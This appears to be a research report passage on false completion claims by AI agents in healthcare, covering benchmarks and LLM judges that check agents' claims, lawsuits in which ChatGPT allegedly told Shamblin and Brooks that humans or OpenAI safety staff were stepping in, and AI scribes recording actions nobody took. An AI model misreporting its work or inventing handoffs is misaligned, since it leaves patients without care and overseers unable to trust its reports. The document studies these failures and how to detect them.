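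### Planted faults and a second model as reviewer

A hospital might have another language model review each run. Outside medicine, LLM judges were poor at telling false successes from real ones. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested them on clinical orders by planting errors in correct runs. She began with 193 correct *MedAgentBench* runs, 137 by agents and 56 scripted, and made 416 faulty copies with one error each. The errors were:

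- an action on the wrong patient
- a dose ten times too high or too low
- a wrong unit
- an order that ignored a laboratory result
- a skipped laboratory check
- a misreported value
- a wrong code for a test, drug or referral
- a false completion

Each of the 60 false completions was made by deleting the POST request and keeping a final answer that reported the action as done. Six open-weight models then judged the faulty and correct runs separately.

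The judges' performance depended mostly on what information they were given. Ghafouri measured how much more often a judge flagged a faulty run than its correct original, so a judge that flags everything scores zero. For errors that left the final answer unchanged, judges given only the task and that answer scored −0.01 and flagged more than half of the correct runs. The score rose to 0.46 when they were also given the agent's tool calls, and to 0.81 when the server's replies were added. Including the agent's written reasoning did not help overall, and it made misreported values harder to catch.

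When given the whole run, the six language-model judges caught 80% of the false completions on average, and their majority vote caught 90%. A rule-based program that compared the orders the agent claimed with those it had submitted caught all 60.

The rule-based program missed all 60 wrong codes, while a majority vote of the judges caught every one. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check. The judges did worst on misreported values, and their majority vote caught only 35% of them. Ghafouri read 40 explanations in which a judge had rated such a run safe, and nine of them mentioned that the value contradicted the record. Together, the rule-based program and the majority vote caught 97% of all the planted faults.

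The planted false completions were the easiest kind to detect because the request was missing from the log. None of the eight faults involved an order that the agent sent but the server refused. *MedAgentBench* can't produce such a refusal, and a program that only matches claims to submitted requests would miss it.

When faults are rare, staff would also have to check many false warnings. Ghafouri calculates that only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be real if one run in a hundred contained a fault, and 63% if five in a hundred did. Agents also make this kind of error without anyone planting it. When she applied the rules to 1,260 unaltered runs by two open-weight agents, a quarter of the runs broke at least one rule. Actions that the agent reported as complete but never submitted were among the most common problems.

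### Tests that save the agent's work

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gives agents much longer tasks on a server that saves what they write. The 100 tasks come from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, and each takes 27 tool calls on average. The agent can order drugs and tests, make referrals, book appointments and send messages. Each task runs on its own server, so nothing carries over to the next. If a tool call fails, the agent receives the error. Afterwards, programs check the server for the expected orders, and language models grade the reasoning and the written notes.

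GPT-5.5 did best in the May 2026 results, completing 46.3% of the tasks in a single attempt and 28% in all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 31.7% and 18%. Both models now have successors. These scores are lower than the 98% on the older benchmark largely because the tasks are longer and harder, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of saving writes.

Most of the failures were in clinical reasoning. But when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed to carry out an action, the usual cause was what Liu and colleagues call an output gap, where the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order. In their worked example, Claude Opus 4.6 included a cardiology referral in its plan for a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency but never created the referral.

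The plan is to refer her "if BP remains poorly controlled after 4-6 weeks", and the agent's closing summary repeats the condition. A careful reader would not conclude that the referral had gone out, although the case at first looks like a false completion claim. Output gaps are a good place to look for such claims, but someone would have to read the wording of each note to count them.

The 43 tasks in *FHIR-AgentEval* (Mokssit, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) are closer to the work of a booking agent and cover appointment management and genetic testing. The agent's requests run on a server that the researchers can reset, and fixed rules check both the agent's answer and the data on the server afterward. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, each task runs three times. The main finding is that agents with a memory of lessons from earlier tasks chose the wrong tool less often, and the best version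 raised success on new tasks by 9.1%.

*PatientAgentBench* also saves the changes an agent makes in its simulated clinic. When the agent books a slot, later searches show it as taken, and when it requests a refill, the number of remaining refills falls. If an agent claimed a booking it never made, later searches would still show the slot as open. Ghafouri says a jury of language models does the grading, using criteria grounded in clinicians' judgement. Her results suggest that such a jury needs to see the tool replies as well as the conversation.

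*Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called WARD, which has no live record server. In its interactive part, software replays ten real hospital stays, tracks what has happened so far and gives the agent feedback on whether each action moved the case forward. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of four models, completed 38% of the recorded steps.

Only 11.46% of the four models' actions advanced a case, but the rest were not all errors. Another 53% were valid actions for which the original record held no result. More worrying, 28% were actions the agent attempted before meeting their prerequisites.

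In one WARD case, the agent's report was clearly false. GPT-5.6 Terra performed simulated cancer surgery before the biopsy result was available, read the result afterwards, and then stated that the surgery had followed confirmation by biopsy. Both events had taken place, so a check that only confirmed they had occurred would have missed the error, which showed in the order of the tool calls. Ding and colleagues found it by reading the case. None of WARD's automatic measures for the interactive cases counts such contradictions.

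### What a test of completion claims needs

A benchmark has to save the agent's writes so that testers can compare the agent's claims with them. It also has to return real errors, and preferably provoke some. A tester could make the server refuse a referral, time out during a booking or save an order as an unsigned draft, and then check what the agent tells the patient.

The grader then has to compare each claim in the agent's final message with the saved records. A single pass-or-fail mark isn't enough, because an honest report of failure gets the same mark as a false claim of success. A useful score would give the share of false claims of success, as Advani's did for customer service, but only among runs in which the action did not happen.

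Checking a claim against a record takes care, because the existence of a record can be misleading. Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatientFlowSynth* that a medication request in FHIR shows that someone asked for a drug, not that the patient received it. In one test of chart-reading agents, they changed a vaccination record from "completed" to "not done". The model found and cited the right record, but reported conflicting evidence even though the record plainly refuted the claim.

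GPT-5.6 Luna fully met a strict standard for answers, citations and searches in 40.7% of the main tasks. The figure rose to 51.3% when the instructions explained how FHIR marks a finished visit. A grader should therefore apply explicit rules for what each status means rather than rely on a language model to interpret it.

Finally, a benchmark has to run each task more than once. If an agent makes a false claim on a given task one time in five, a single attempt would miss the problem 80% of the time, three independent attempts about half the time, and five about a third of the time.

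None of these benchmarks reports the result of all four steps. FHIR-AgentEval comes closest, since it runs requests on a working server, checks both the answer and the saved records, and repeats each task. But Mokssit and colleagues report task success, which combines false claims with all other failures. PhysicianBench saves writes, returns errors and uses three runs, so it would mainly need a grader that compares the agent's closing message with the orders on the server.

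Even with that addition, these tests would check only some of a ward agent's claims. They can confirm that a referral is in a database, but the simulation has no community team to open or reject it. The tests also include little psychiatry. It accounts for 5 of the 100 tasks in PhysicianBench, and all ten of WARD's interactive cases are breast or thyroid surgery.

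## How false completion reports harm patients

When a ward agent falsely reports that it has sent a referral, most of the harm comes from what people then fail to do. Suppose the agent tells a patient on Friday, "I have referred you to the community team and they will ring you," and no referral exists. The patient waits for the call. The ward nurse sees "referral sent" on the discharge checklist and moves on. Two weeks later the family doctor reads the same entry, assumes the team has taken on the case and doesn't refer the patient again. All three would probably have acted if the agent had not reported a referral.

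When an AI agent falsely reports that it has sent a referral, the community team can't catch the mistake because it has never heard of the patient. Staff can follow up when a booked patient misses an appointment because they have an empty slot and a name to call, but they have neither for a patient who was never referred.

Suppose the agent reports on Friday that it couldn't send the referral. The nurse can phone the team before the patient leaves, and the delay is perhaps an hour. Staff know to retry a reported failure, but a false report of success can go unnoticed until something contradicts it. A false booking is discovered at the latest when the patient arrives on Tuesday at 10 and the receptionist can't find the appointment. If the patient was promised a phone call instead, there is no set time when the error would be discovered, and someone with severe depression may take the silence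 to mean that the team doesn't want to help.

Many false reports will do no lasting damage. The nurse may phone the team anyway to discuss the case, or the patient's sister may chase the referral. A false report harms a patient only when the action mattered, people relied on the report, and nobody carried out the action in time. The time available varies widely. A late refill of a skin cream is a nuisance, but a gap in lithium, a mood stabiliser, can lead to a relapse, and a person who is thinking about suicide tonight may have no time at all.

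### A promised human who did not come

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate of Texas A&M University, died by suicide in July 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot. Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera reviewed nearly 70 pages of chats from his last hours and excerpts from thousands more for their CNN article *You’re not rushing. You’re just ready*.

Early that month, after Shamblin wrote about not wanting to exist, ChatGPT replied, "i'm letting a human take over from here." It said this person was trained to support him and told him to "hang tight". When Shamblin asked whether it could really do that, ChatGPT answered, "nah, man – i can't do that myself," and added that the message "pops up automatically when stuff gets real heavy".

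One question was enough to get a retraction. But a language model also generated the retraction, and what it says about its own software may not describe how the original message came about.

On the night he died, Shamblin repeatedly told ChatGPT that he was about to end his life, and ChatGPT again wrote that it would let a human take over. According to the family's lawsuit, ChatGPT does not appear to offer such a feature. When Shamblin repeated what he had written, ChatGPT gave him the number of a suicide crisis line for the first time in a conversation that had lasted about four and a half hours.

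A crisis line is real, but a person in crisis has to call it. With a handoff, meaning the transfer of responsibility for someone from an agent to a named human or service, the person only has to wait. If an agent says "hang tight" when no handoff has happened, it is telling the person to wait for help when nobody is coming.

This doesn't establish that the message contributed to Shamblin's death. He had already learned in July that no human was coming, so he may not have believed the message the second time. According to CNN, he replied by resending his previous message, which doesn't indicate that he was waiting for anyone.

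In his parents' case against OpenAI, the false "handoff to a human" is one of several ways in which the company allegedly aided or encouraged the suicide, according to a law firm's summary, McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). The parents also allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thinking and drew him away from other people. They are the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of manslaughter, according to their lawyers' case page, Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. OpenAI told CNN that it was reviewing the filings and that in October 2025 it had updated ChatGPT to recognise distress better and guide people towards real-world support.

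### An escalation that nobody received

In February 2026, the Superior Court of California brought Shamblin's case together with several others, including one by Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Brooks survived, and his case contains a much longer series of false reports.

Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on Brooks's behalf, alleges that ChatGPT drove him into delusions in May 2025. He had no earlier mental illness. He came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments, and he spent more than 300 hours with ChatGPT in 21 days. He then described his discoveries to a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were true close to zero.

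After Brooks had begun to break free, he asked ChatGPT to alert OpenAI's safety staff to what it had done. According to the complaint, it answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". In another conversation, it told him that his distress had automatically triggered an alert and that it had also triggered one manually.

Brooks asked for proof. ChatGPT replied that their session had already sent OpenAI several critical flags, and it described the chat as "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". It also listed the categories of harm involved. According to the complaint, ChatGPT made up these details, and users had no way to trigger a human review through it.

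Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the chats. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Adler had worked at the company for four years and understood that ChatGPT lacked this ability. He still found the messages so convincing that he wondered whether OpenAI had added the ability since he left. He asked the company, which confirmed that it had not.

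Adler had to write to OpenAI to find out, so an ordinary user had little chance of working it out from the chat. Asking for proof made matters worse, because only the software that had made the claim could answer, and it produced a second claim with more detail, which tends to make a claim more believable.

Despite the false reports, Brooks also sought help by emailing OpenAI's support desk. The complaint says that several emails went by before a person answered. Adler told Nolan that the replies were largely generic, such as advice on personalisation settings, and that support staff did not pass the case to the safety team. Because the real route also worked badly, nobody can say how long the false reports delayed help, if at all. But the case does document that a man in acute distress received repeated, specific and false assurances that people were looking into his situation.

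OpenAI told Nolan that these conversations took place with an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. In August 2025 the company also described plans to escalate some conversations to human reviewers when a user indicates a risk of physical harm. That helps, but "a human will review this" can now be true in some conversations and false in others, and users can't tell which from the sentence alone. Even when it is true, the reviewer works at a software company and is not a counsellor who joins the chat.

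In both cases ChatGPT was working as a plain chatbot, with no referral software that could have failed and no error message to misread.

### How often chatbots misstate what they can do

Two lawsuits can't show how common such statements are. The largest collection of comparable conversations comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). It consists of chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot and whose logs showed signs of delusion. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, the model in the Shamblin and Brooks cases.

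The researchers defined 28 features of a message and used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to check every message for them. One was the chatbot misrepresenting its own capabilities. Averaged across the 19 people, the model flagged this in 36.7% of the chatbot's messages, and it flagged at least five such messages in every person's log.

That figure is much too high to be a rate of false completion claims, because the definition covers claims to any ability or limit the chatbot lacks, including physical acts, access to private data and promises it can't keep. The researchers' example of a match comes from sexual role-play. A false "I have alerted someone" would count, but they did not count such statements separately.

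The model also applied the definition loosely. Researchers checked 20 messages for this feature by hand. The model had marked 14 of them as misrepresentations, but most of the human raters agreed with it on only five. If that ratio held for all the messages, the share would fall from 36.7% to about 13%, though 20 messages are far too few for a firm correction. The raters were unanimous on only 12 of the 20, which suggests the definition is hard to apply.

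The logs also don't represent ordinary users, since people sent them in because something had gone wrong. Moore and colleagues found that conversations tended to run longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities. Such claims may keep people talking to the chatbot when they could be talking to someone who can help. It's equally possible that people who were already absorbed in the conversation wrote more and so prompted more of these claims.

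A chatbot can also prevent the misunderstanding by saying plainly what it can't do, such as call an ambulance. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested how 17 current chatbots respond when a suicidal user turns down a referral. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026. In each one, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then kept refusing outside help until the chatbot stopped recommending it or the user had refused ten times.

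Every chatbot recommended outside help at the start, and in 99.7% of conversations it did so in its first reply. After the refusals began, the chatbots acknowledged some limitation of their own in an average of 35.5% of replies, ranging from 1.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 93.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In four of the five product lines that the researchers tested in two versions, the newer version acknowledged limitations less often.

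It is unknown how often the chatbots said they could not summon help. The language model that coded the replies was given a category for this, with being unable to call emergency services as the example. But the researchers analysed only whether a reply acknowledged any limitation, so "I can't feel it the way you do" would count the same as "I can't send anyone to you."

Even the 35.5% figure depends on which language model codes the replies. When Nepal and colleagues gave a sample of 200 replies to other models, one found acknowledgements in 3.8% of the replies it could process and another in 14%, compared with 12.5% for the model used in the study. Failing to mention limitations is also less serious than making a false claim of help. The study didn't record whether chatbots claimed to have contacted someone, so it doesn't show whether what happened to Shamblin and Brooks still happens with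 current models.

It did find a subtler problem. The sooner a chatbot stopped recommending outside help, the more often it presented itself as the user's support. In one conversation, a user who had disclosed suicidal thoughts said they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. Claude Opus 5 asked about the user's safety but no longer recommended outside help, and wrote, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." But a chatbot of this kind will not notice or call anyone if the user falls silent, and the user may not know that.

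Safety tests for mental-health chatbots don't cover false handoffs well. A prominent one, VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), scores whether a chatbot recognises suicide risk and directs the user to help such as a crisis line or emergency care. It scores only the conversation, so it doesn't check whether a counsellor actually picked up. "I'm connecting you to a counsellor now" may look like good guidance to a grader that sees only the text. California's law on companion chatbots likewise requires a referral to crisis services, which a chatbot can provide just by sending a message.

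Testing for false handoffs would require a real or simulated counsellor queue that sometimes refuses or fails to answer. The tester could then compare what the chatbot told the user with what the queue received.

### The weeks after a psychiatric ward

Agents in health services mostly handle appointments, so their false reports are more likely to leave a patient without a visit than without a crisis counsellor. No study has followed patients after an AI agent falsely reported booking their visits. The case for taking such errors seriously rests on what happens to people who don't receive follow-up care after leaving a psychiatric ward.

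The risk of suicide is highest just after discharge from psychiatric hospital. Chung, Hadzi-Pavlovic and colleagues (2019) pooled earlier studies in *Meta-analysis of suicide rates in the first week and the first month after psychiatric hospitalisation* and estimated 2,950 suicides per 100,000 person-years in the first week and 2,060 in the first month. A person-year is one person followed for one year, so these are the numbers of people per 100,000 who would die by suicide in a year if the early risk lasted that long. The worldwide rate in the general population is around 9 per 100,000 a year.

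The estimates amount to roughly one suicide per 1,800 patients in the first week after discharge and one per 580 in the first month. The underlying studies differed widely, and the margin of error for the first-week rate runs from 1,740 to 5,000 suicides per 100,000 person-years. Still, an appointment "for Tuesday at 10" falls in the most dangerous week many of these patients will face, and an error that takes two weeks to surface would go unnoticed for that entire week.

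It is harder to establish whether an early appointment lowers the risk. Fontanella, Warner and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Timely Outpatient Mental Health Services for Youths After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Risk of Death by Suicide*, followed 139,694 people aged 10 to 18 in 33 American states who had been in hospital for psychiatric care. All had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Those who had a mental-health visit within seven days of discharge were 56% less likely to die by suicide between day 8 and day 180 than those who did not. The margin of error was wide, from 17% to 77%.

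Counting deaths only from day 8 avoids one bias. A young person who died on day 3 could not have attended a visit on day 5, so including such deaths would have made visits look protective even if they had no effect.

The larger problem is confounding, meaning that something else may explain both the visit and the survival. Young people who attend within a week may have parents who drive them there, may be less ill or may want treatment more. The researchers adjusted for differences they could see in the insurance records, but those records contain little about how determined a family is or how much a patient wants treatment. The visits therefore probably account for only part of the 56%, and nobody knows how large a part.

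A false booking takes away the visit but does not change the patient's family or motivation. If motivation explains most of the association, the figure is confounded and overstates what such a patient loses. However, a motivated patient would probably have phoned around for another appointment if the agent had admitted it could not book one, and the false report removes the reason to phone.

Nepal and colleagues point out that many people discharged from emergency care after a suicidal crisis never attend the follow-up that staff referred them to. Services can phone patients who miss a visit, but the clinic's software lists a missed visit only if somebody booked it. A patient whose appointment was never booked won't appear on that list.

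### Results that nobody passes on

The same pattern appears with test results outside psychiatry, where researchers have measured it for longer. *Frequency of Failure to Inform Patients of Clinically Significant Outpatient Test Results* (Casalino, Dunham and colleagues, 2009) reviewed the records of 5,434 patients at 23 American primary care practices and found 1,889 clearly abnormal results. For 135 of these (7.1%), there was no sign that anyone had told the patient. The rate ranged from zero to about a quarter across practices.

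The reviewers could only read what staff had written down. Some of the 135 patients counted as uninformed may have heard their results from a doctor who forgot to make a note. A note saying "patient informed" when nobody had called would have counted as a success. This kind of record review can't detect false completion reports, so the 7.1% failure rate leaves out any patients who were falsely recorded as informed.

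An agent that logged every attempted call as "informed" would produce such entries. In the mammogram calls described earlier, the results were normal, so a missed call did little harm. If a result were abnormal, the false entry would leave the doctor no reason to try again.

In *Timely Follow-up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2009) tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans in the health system for American military veterans. Four weeks later, 7.7% of the scans had received no timely follow-up. Even when a clinician had acknowledged the alert, the share was 7.3%, compared with 9.7% when nobody had, a difference small enough to be chance.

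Acknowledging the alert was a kind of completion report, because it recorded in the software that a clinician had dealt with the message. In about one case in 14, no timely action followed. Nearly all the scans without timely follow-up later turned out to need further tests or treatment. Neither study measured how many patients became sicker or died because of the delay.

The clinicians in these studies were busy and were not lying. Their lapses show what happens to patients when a task looks finished but isn't, though not how often an AI agent would create that situation. An agent might do better than a distracted doctor, since it can phone every patient on the list the same afternoon, but it might also do worse, because one faulty setting can put the same false entry into thousands of records in a night.

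### Slower harms

Some harm takes months to appear, because clinicians can copy a false entry into later notes. If an agent records "safety plan reviewed" without having discussed the plan with the patient, the next clinician may repeat the line in a new note, and another may cite both notes as evidence that the patient knows the plan well. The entries then seem to confirm each other, though they all come from the same false record.

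A false entry can also shift the blame onto the patient. If the notes contain "booked for Tuesday at 10" but no record of a visit, a later reader will probably conclude that the patient didn't turn up. Some services close a case after missed appointments, so the patient could lose their place over an appointment that was never booked. A patient who protests would be contradicting the written record, and people with a history of psychosis may find it especially hard to be believed.

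Payments also depend on these records. An insurer may pay for a counselling session because the notes describe one, and a clinic may pay its software supplier for a booking because the agent reported success. The patient can receive a bill for care that nobody gave. Health services use insurance claims to measure their performance, and Fontanella and colleagues used Medicaid claims to identify follow-up visits. If agents' false entries led to claims, hospital performance figures and research would both overstate how many patients received care.

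Falsified entries by human staff have had consequences of this kind, most starkly when staff on psychiatric wards recorded checks that nobody carried out. False reports by AI agents could lead to wrong entries spreading, bills for care that was never given, and cases being closed in error, but these harms are so far inferred from how records work.

There is some direct evidence of lost trust, though from very few people. Nolan reports that Brooks told the New York Times he felt deeply betrayed by the technology. The retraction in July gave Shamblin good reason to disregard the same message later. Lost trust can also undermine honest services. A clinic may use much the same words to announce a handoff in which a nurse does join the conversation within a minute. A patient who has already waited once for a human who never came may close the window before the nurse arrives.

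The documented harm from AI is therefore narrower than the possible harm. Chat logs show a chatbot telling two people in severe distress that humans were stepping in. OpenAI has confirmed that this was false in Brooks's case, and Brooks has described what it was like to find out. The idea that an AI agent's false report could lead to a missed appointment, an untreated illness or a death is inferred from services staffed by people. The inference is reasonable because the patient, the nurse and the family doctor read the same words in the record whether a person or a program wrote them.

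## Errors in medical notes written by clinicians and by AI

The patient's notes are a natural place to check an agent's claim, but agreement between them does not prove the claim. A medical note is also only a report that somebody wrote after the event, and usually nobody has compared it with what happened. If the ward agent says that a nurse went through the safety plan and the notes match, both could still be wrong.

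### Comparing the note with the visit

To measure how accurate notes are, researchers need an account of the visit that doesn't come from whoever wrote the note. They can put an observer with a checklist in the room, record the conversation, or send in an actor who poses as a patient and follows a script. Oxford University Press (2016) compares these actors, called unannounced standardized patients, to mystery shoppers.

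In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) used observers and audio recorders to follow nine licensed emergency medicine residents through 180 visits at two teaching hospitals between 2016 and 2018. The residents believed the study was about how they spent their time.

In an emergency note, the doctor usually lists the body systems they asked about, such as the heart, lungs and skin, and those they examined. In the notes, doctors recorded asking about 1,961 systems, and the recordings confirmed 755 of these (38.5%). The doctors also recorded examining 1,429 systems in ways an onlooker could have noticed, such as listening to the lungs with a stethoscope, and the observers confirmed 760 of these (53.2%).

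One stock phrase accounted for much of the gap between the questions doctors documented and those that were confirmed. In 97 of 177 notes, the doctor had written that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. When they excluded the phrase, the confirmed share rose to 54.2%.

Unsupported examinations were more common for body parts that had little to do with the complaint. When patients came in with abdominal or urinary problems, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of those regions, compared with 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose and throat. So a note seems more trustworthy about the problem that brought the patient in than about other findings, which could include "no suicidal thoughts" if the patient came in with a broken wrist.

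The study included only nine doctors, all from one training programme, and three others withdrew their data when they learned what it was really about. Some of the unconfirmed examinations probably did take place. Most of the observers were undergraduates, who may have missed examinations that a doctor would notice, and a doctor may have gone back to a patient when no observer was there. The study left out psychiatric examinations because entries such as "normal affect" rarely describe anything an observer could confirm.

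Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate is the medical record?*, sent actors with hidden audio recorders to 36 physicians and compared the recordings with 105 notes. The physicians left out 455 findings and wrote down 181 that were not on the recordings, and 90% of the notes contained at least one error. A few of the 181 may have been real, because an audio recording can miss a silent examination, such as a glance at a swollen ankle.

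In both studies, doctors recorded things that the independent account did not support. Some older research is more reassuring on this point. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, includes a comparison of doctors' notes with audio recordings. When doctors had not advised a patient about smoking, 99% of their notes correctly contained no record of such advice, though doctors who had given it wrote it down only 31% of the time.

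Even with that 99%, many entries can be false if doctors rarely give the advice. Suppose they give it in 10 of every 100 visits. They would record it in about three of those 10 visits and make about one false entry in the other 90, so roughly one entry in four would be false.

### How honest errors get into notes

Some false entries are deliberate, as when ward staff sign for safety checks they never made, but many are made without bad intent. For example, a doctor can use a template to insert a complete normal examination with one click, and must then delete whatever they didn't do. If they forget to delete something, the note contains a false statement, whereas a doctor who forgets something when writing on a blank page just leaves it out.

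Copied text can start out accurate and become outdated over time. "Sleeping well, no side effects" may be true on Monday but no longer true on Thursday, when somebody pastes it into a new note. In *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records*, a survey in Estonia, Finland, Norway and Sweden, almost half of the respondents reported errors in their records. The survey can't establish whether the respondent or the record was right in each case. The paper also cites earlier research in which American veterans complained of outdated copied sections.

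Delay can have a similar effect, since a doctor who writes up a whole shift after it ends may partly record what they usually do rather than what they did. Berdahl and colleagues could not test how much delay, templates or copying contributed to the errors they found.

Payment gives doctors a reason to write more. In 1995, the US agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance for older people, began to tie payment to what the notes contain. In Weiner and colleagues' study, 21 notes justified a higher charge than the recording did, and only 4 justified a lower one. If carelessness alone had caused the errors, they should have raised and lowered the charge about equally often. New payment rules for office visits were due in 2021, after Berdahl and colleagues had collected their data, so the incentive may be weaker now.

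Human scribes do not obviously make notes more accurate. They assisted with nearly every note at one of the two emergency departments and with none at the other, but the confirmed shares were almost the same.

### What AI scribes add

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a visit and drafts the note for a clinician to check and sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. Most of the consultations came from public research collections, including 57 in which British clinicians talked to actors. The researchers wrote another 40.

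One language model searched the notes for possible errors. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each candidate that looked important, and a third settled disagreements. The models upheld at least one error in 177 notes (31.3%). The scribes had no patient record. When the researchers excluded invented identities and dates, which a hospital's software could often fill in, the share fell to 24.8%.

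Several kinds of error amount to false completion claims, because the note records an action that nobody took.

| What the note recorded | Consultations affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An examination during a remote visit | 10 | The clinician said that they could not examine the patient, and the note described a rash under "physical examination" |
| A planned test as already done | 11 | Reception still had to arrange a heart tracing, and the note said that the clinic had performed it that day |
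| Advice nobody gave, or answers to questions nobody asked | 8 | The clinician asked whether an earlier doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that advice as part of this visit |
| Options as issued prescriptions | 4 | The clinician offered a choice of two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed |
| A treatment the clinician had taken back | 1 | The clinician suggested a thumb splint and at once changed it to a wrist brace, and the note recorded the thumb splint as applied |

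Most of these errors start from something the patient or clinician actually said. The patient described a rash and the clinician mentioned plans for a heart tracing, but the scribe recorded the rash as observed and the tracing as done. Similarly, the programming agents in Yang and colleagues' study exaggerated a real action more often than they invented one. A reviewer who searches the transcript for "rash" will find it, and may not check whether anyone looked at the skin.

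The 31.3% figure depends heavily on the reviewer's instructions. In a sample of 115 notes, one of the models flagged 27.8% when told to reject any error it could defensibly explain away, and 96.5% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. But the two also accepted as errors all 13 rejected candidates they saw. Either the strict count is too low, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a checker shows them.

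Error rates also look very different when researchers count sentences rather than whole notes. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), which has an author at the AI company Tortus, found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. If such errors fell at random, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one. The two studies' findings may therefore differ less than their headline rates do.

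The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had approved 20 AI scribes for purchase. Each company had submitted notes on recordings of the same two simulated visits. Nine scribes invented content, such as a referral for therapy, blood tests or the statement "no masses found". Twelve wrote down a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental-health problems in at least one visit.

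Two visits are too few to rank the products, and the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025. The test may also have been too lenient. The evaluators did not watch the companies produce the notes, so the companies could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. Accuracy counted for 4% of the total score, and a company could score zero on accuracy and still win approval.

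Similar errors occur in real clinics. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists who use an ambient scribe describe a draft note that contained the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy". The patient had only told them about past cancer treatment.

None of these studies counted invented suicide-risk assessments. The closest evidence comes from errors in which a scribe recorded answers to questions nobody had asked. "Denies suicidal thoughts" is a common line in psychiatric notes, and a scribe that completes familiar patterns could plausibly write it after a visit in which nobody mentioned suicide. To measure how often this happens, researchers would have to record visits in which the clinician deliberately doesn't ask about suicidal thoughts.

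The opposite error, leaving out a mention of suicidal thoughts, is harder for software to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper by Fox and colleagues, tested eight LLM judge designs on notes that each had a single planted flaw. The judge had to score the flawed note lower than a correct version. The judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered text but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where 0.5 is chance. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but they still missed most omissions.

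### Summaries and the London case

Hospitals also use AI to condense a long record into a page. An August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues examined Epic IP Insights, which does this inside Epic's software. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), they collected 706 summaries from a group of seven hospitals. An automated detector split most of these into single statements and flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 statements as hallucinated, a figure widely reported as 12%. That is about seven flagged statements in an average summary of 60.

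In a check of only five summaries, the detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of statements. If every disagreement was a false alarm, the true rate would be closer to 9%. The tool also drew on only 5.8% of the available notes on average, which may not be a problem because a summary can rightly skip many of the notes in a long record.

In a more favourable evaluation at Stanford, described by TechTarget, physicians reported hallucinations in 2% of 100 summaries and saw no potential for harm in 88%. Physicians giving feedback may notice fewer errors than a program that checks every statement. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that junior doctors there edited AI-written summaries less than physician-written ones, even though senior doctors found more errors in the AI drafts. A clinician's light edit is therefore weak evidence that a draft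 was accurate.

A false summary can lead to further actions. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his twenties who received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse asked him about the diagnosis, and they looked through his record together.

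They found a summary by Annie, an AI tool from the company Anima Health. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary listed chest pain, probable angina (a heart condition), type 2 diabetes and a set of medicines with doses. It gave the hospital's name and address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City". The screening invitation presumably resulted from the diabetes entry.

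An NHS representative called it a one-off human error. A staff member had noticed the mistakes and started correcting them, but got distracted and saved the original version. The practice required a human to review every document, and someone had reviewed this one, so checking only that the review took place would not have revealed the problem. The error came to light because the nurse asked the patient, who knew independently of the record whether he had diabetes.

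### A note as evidence for an agent's claim

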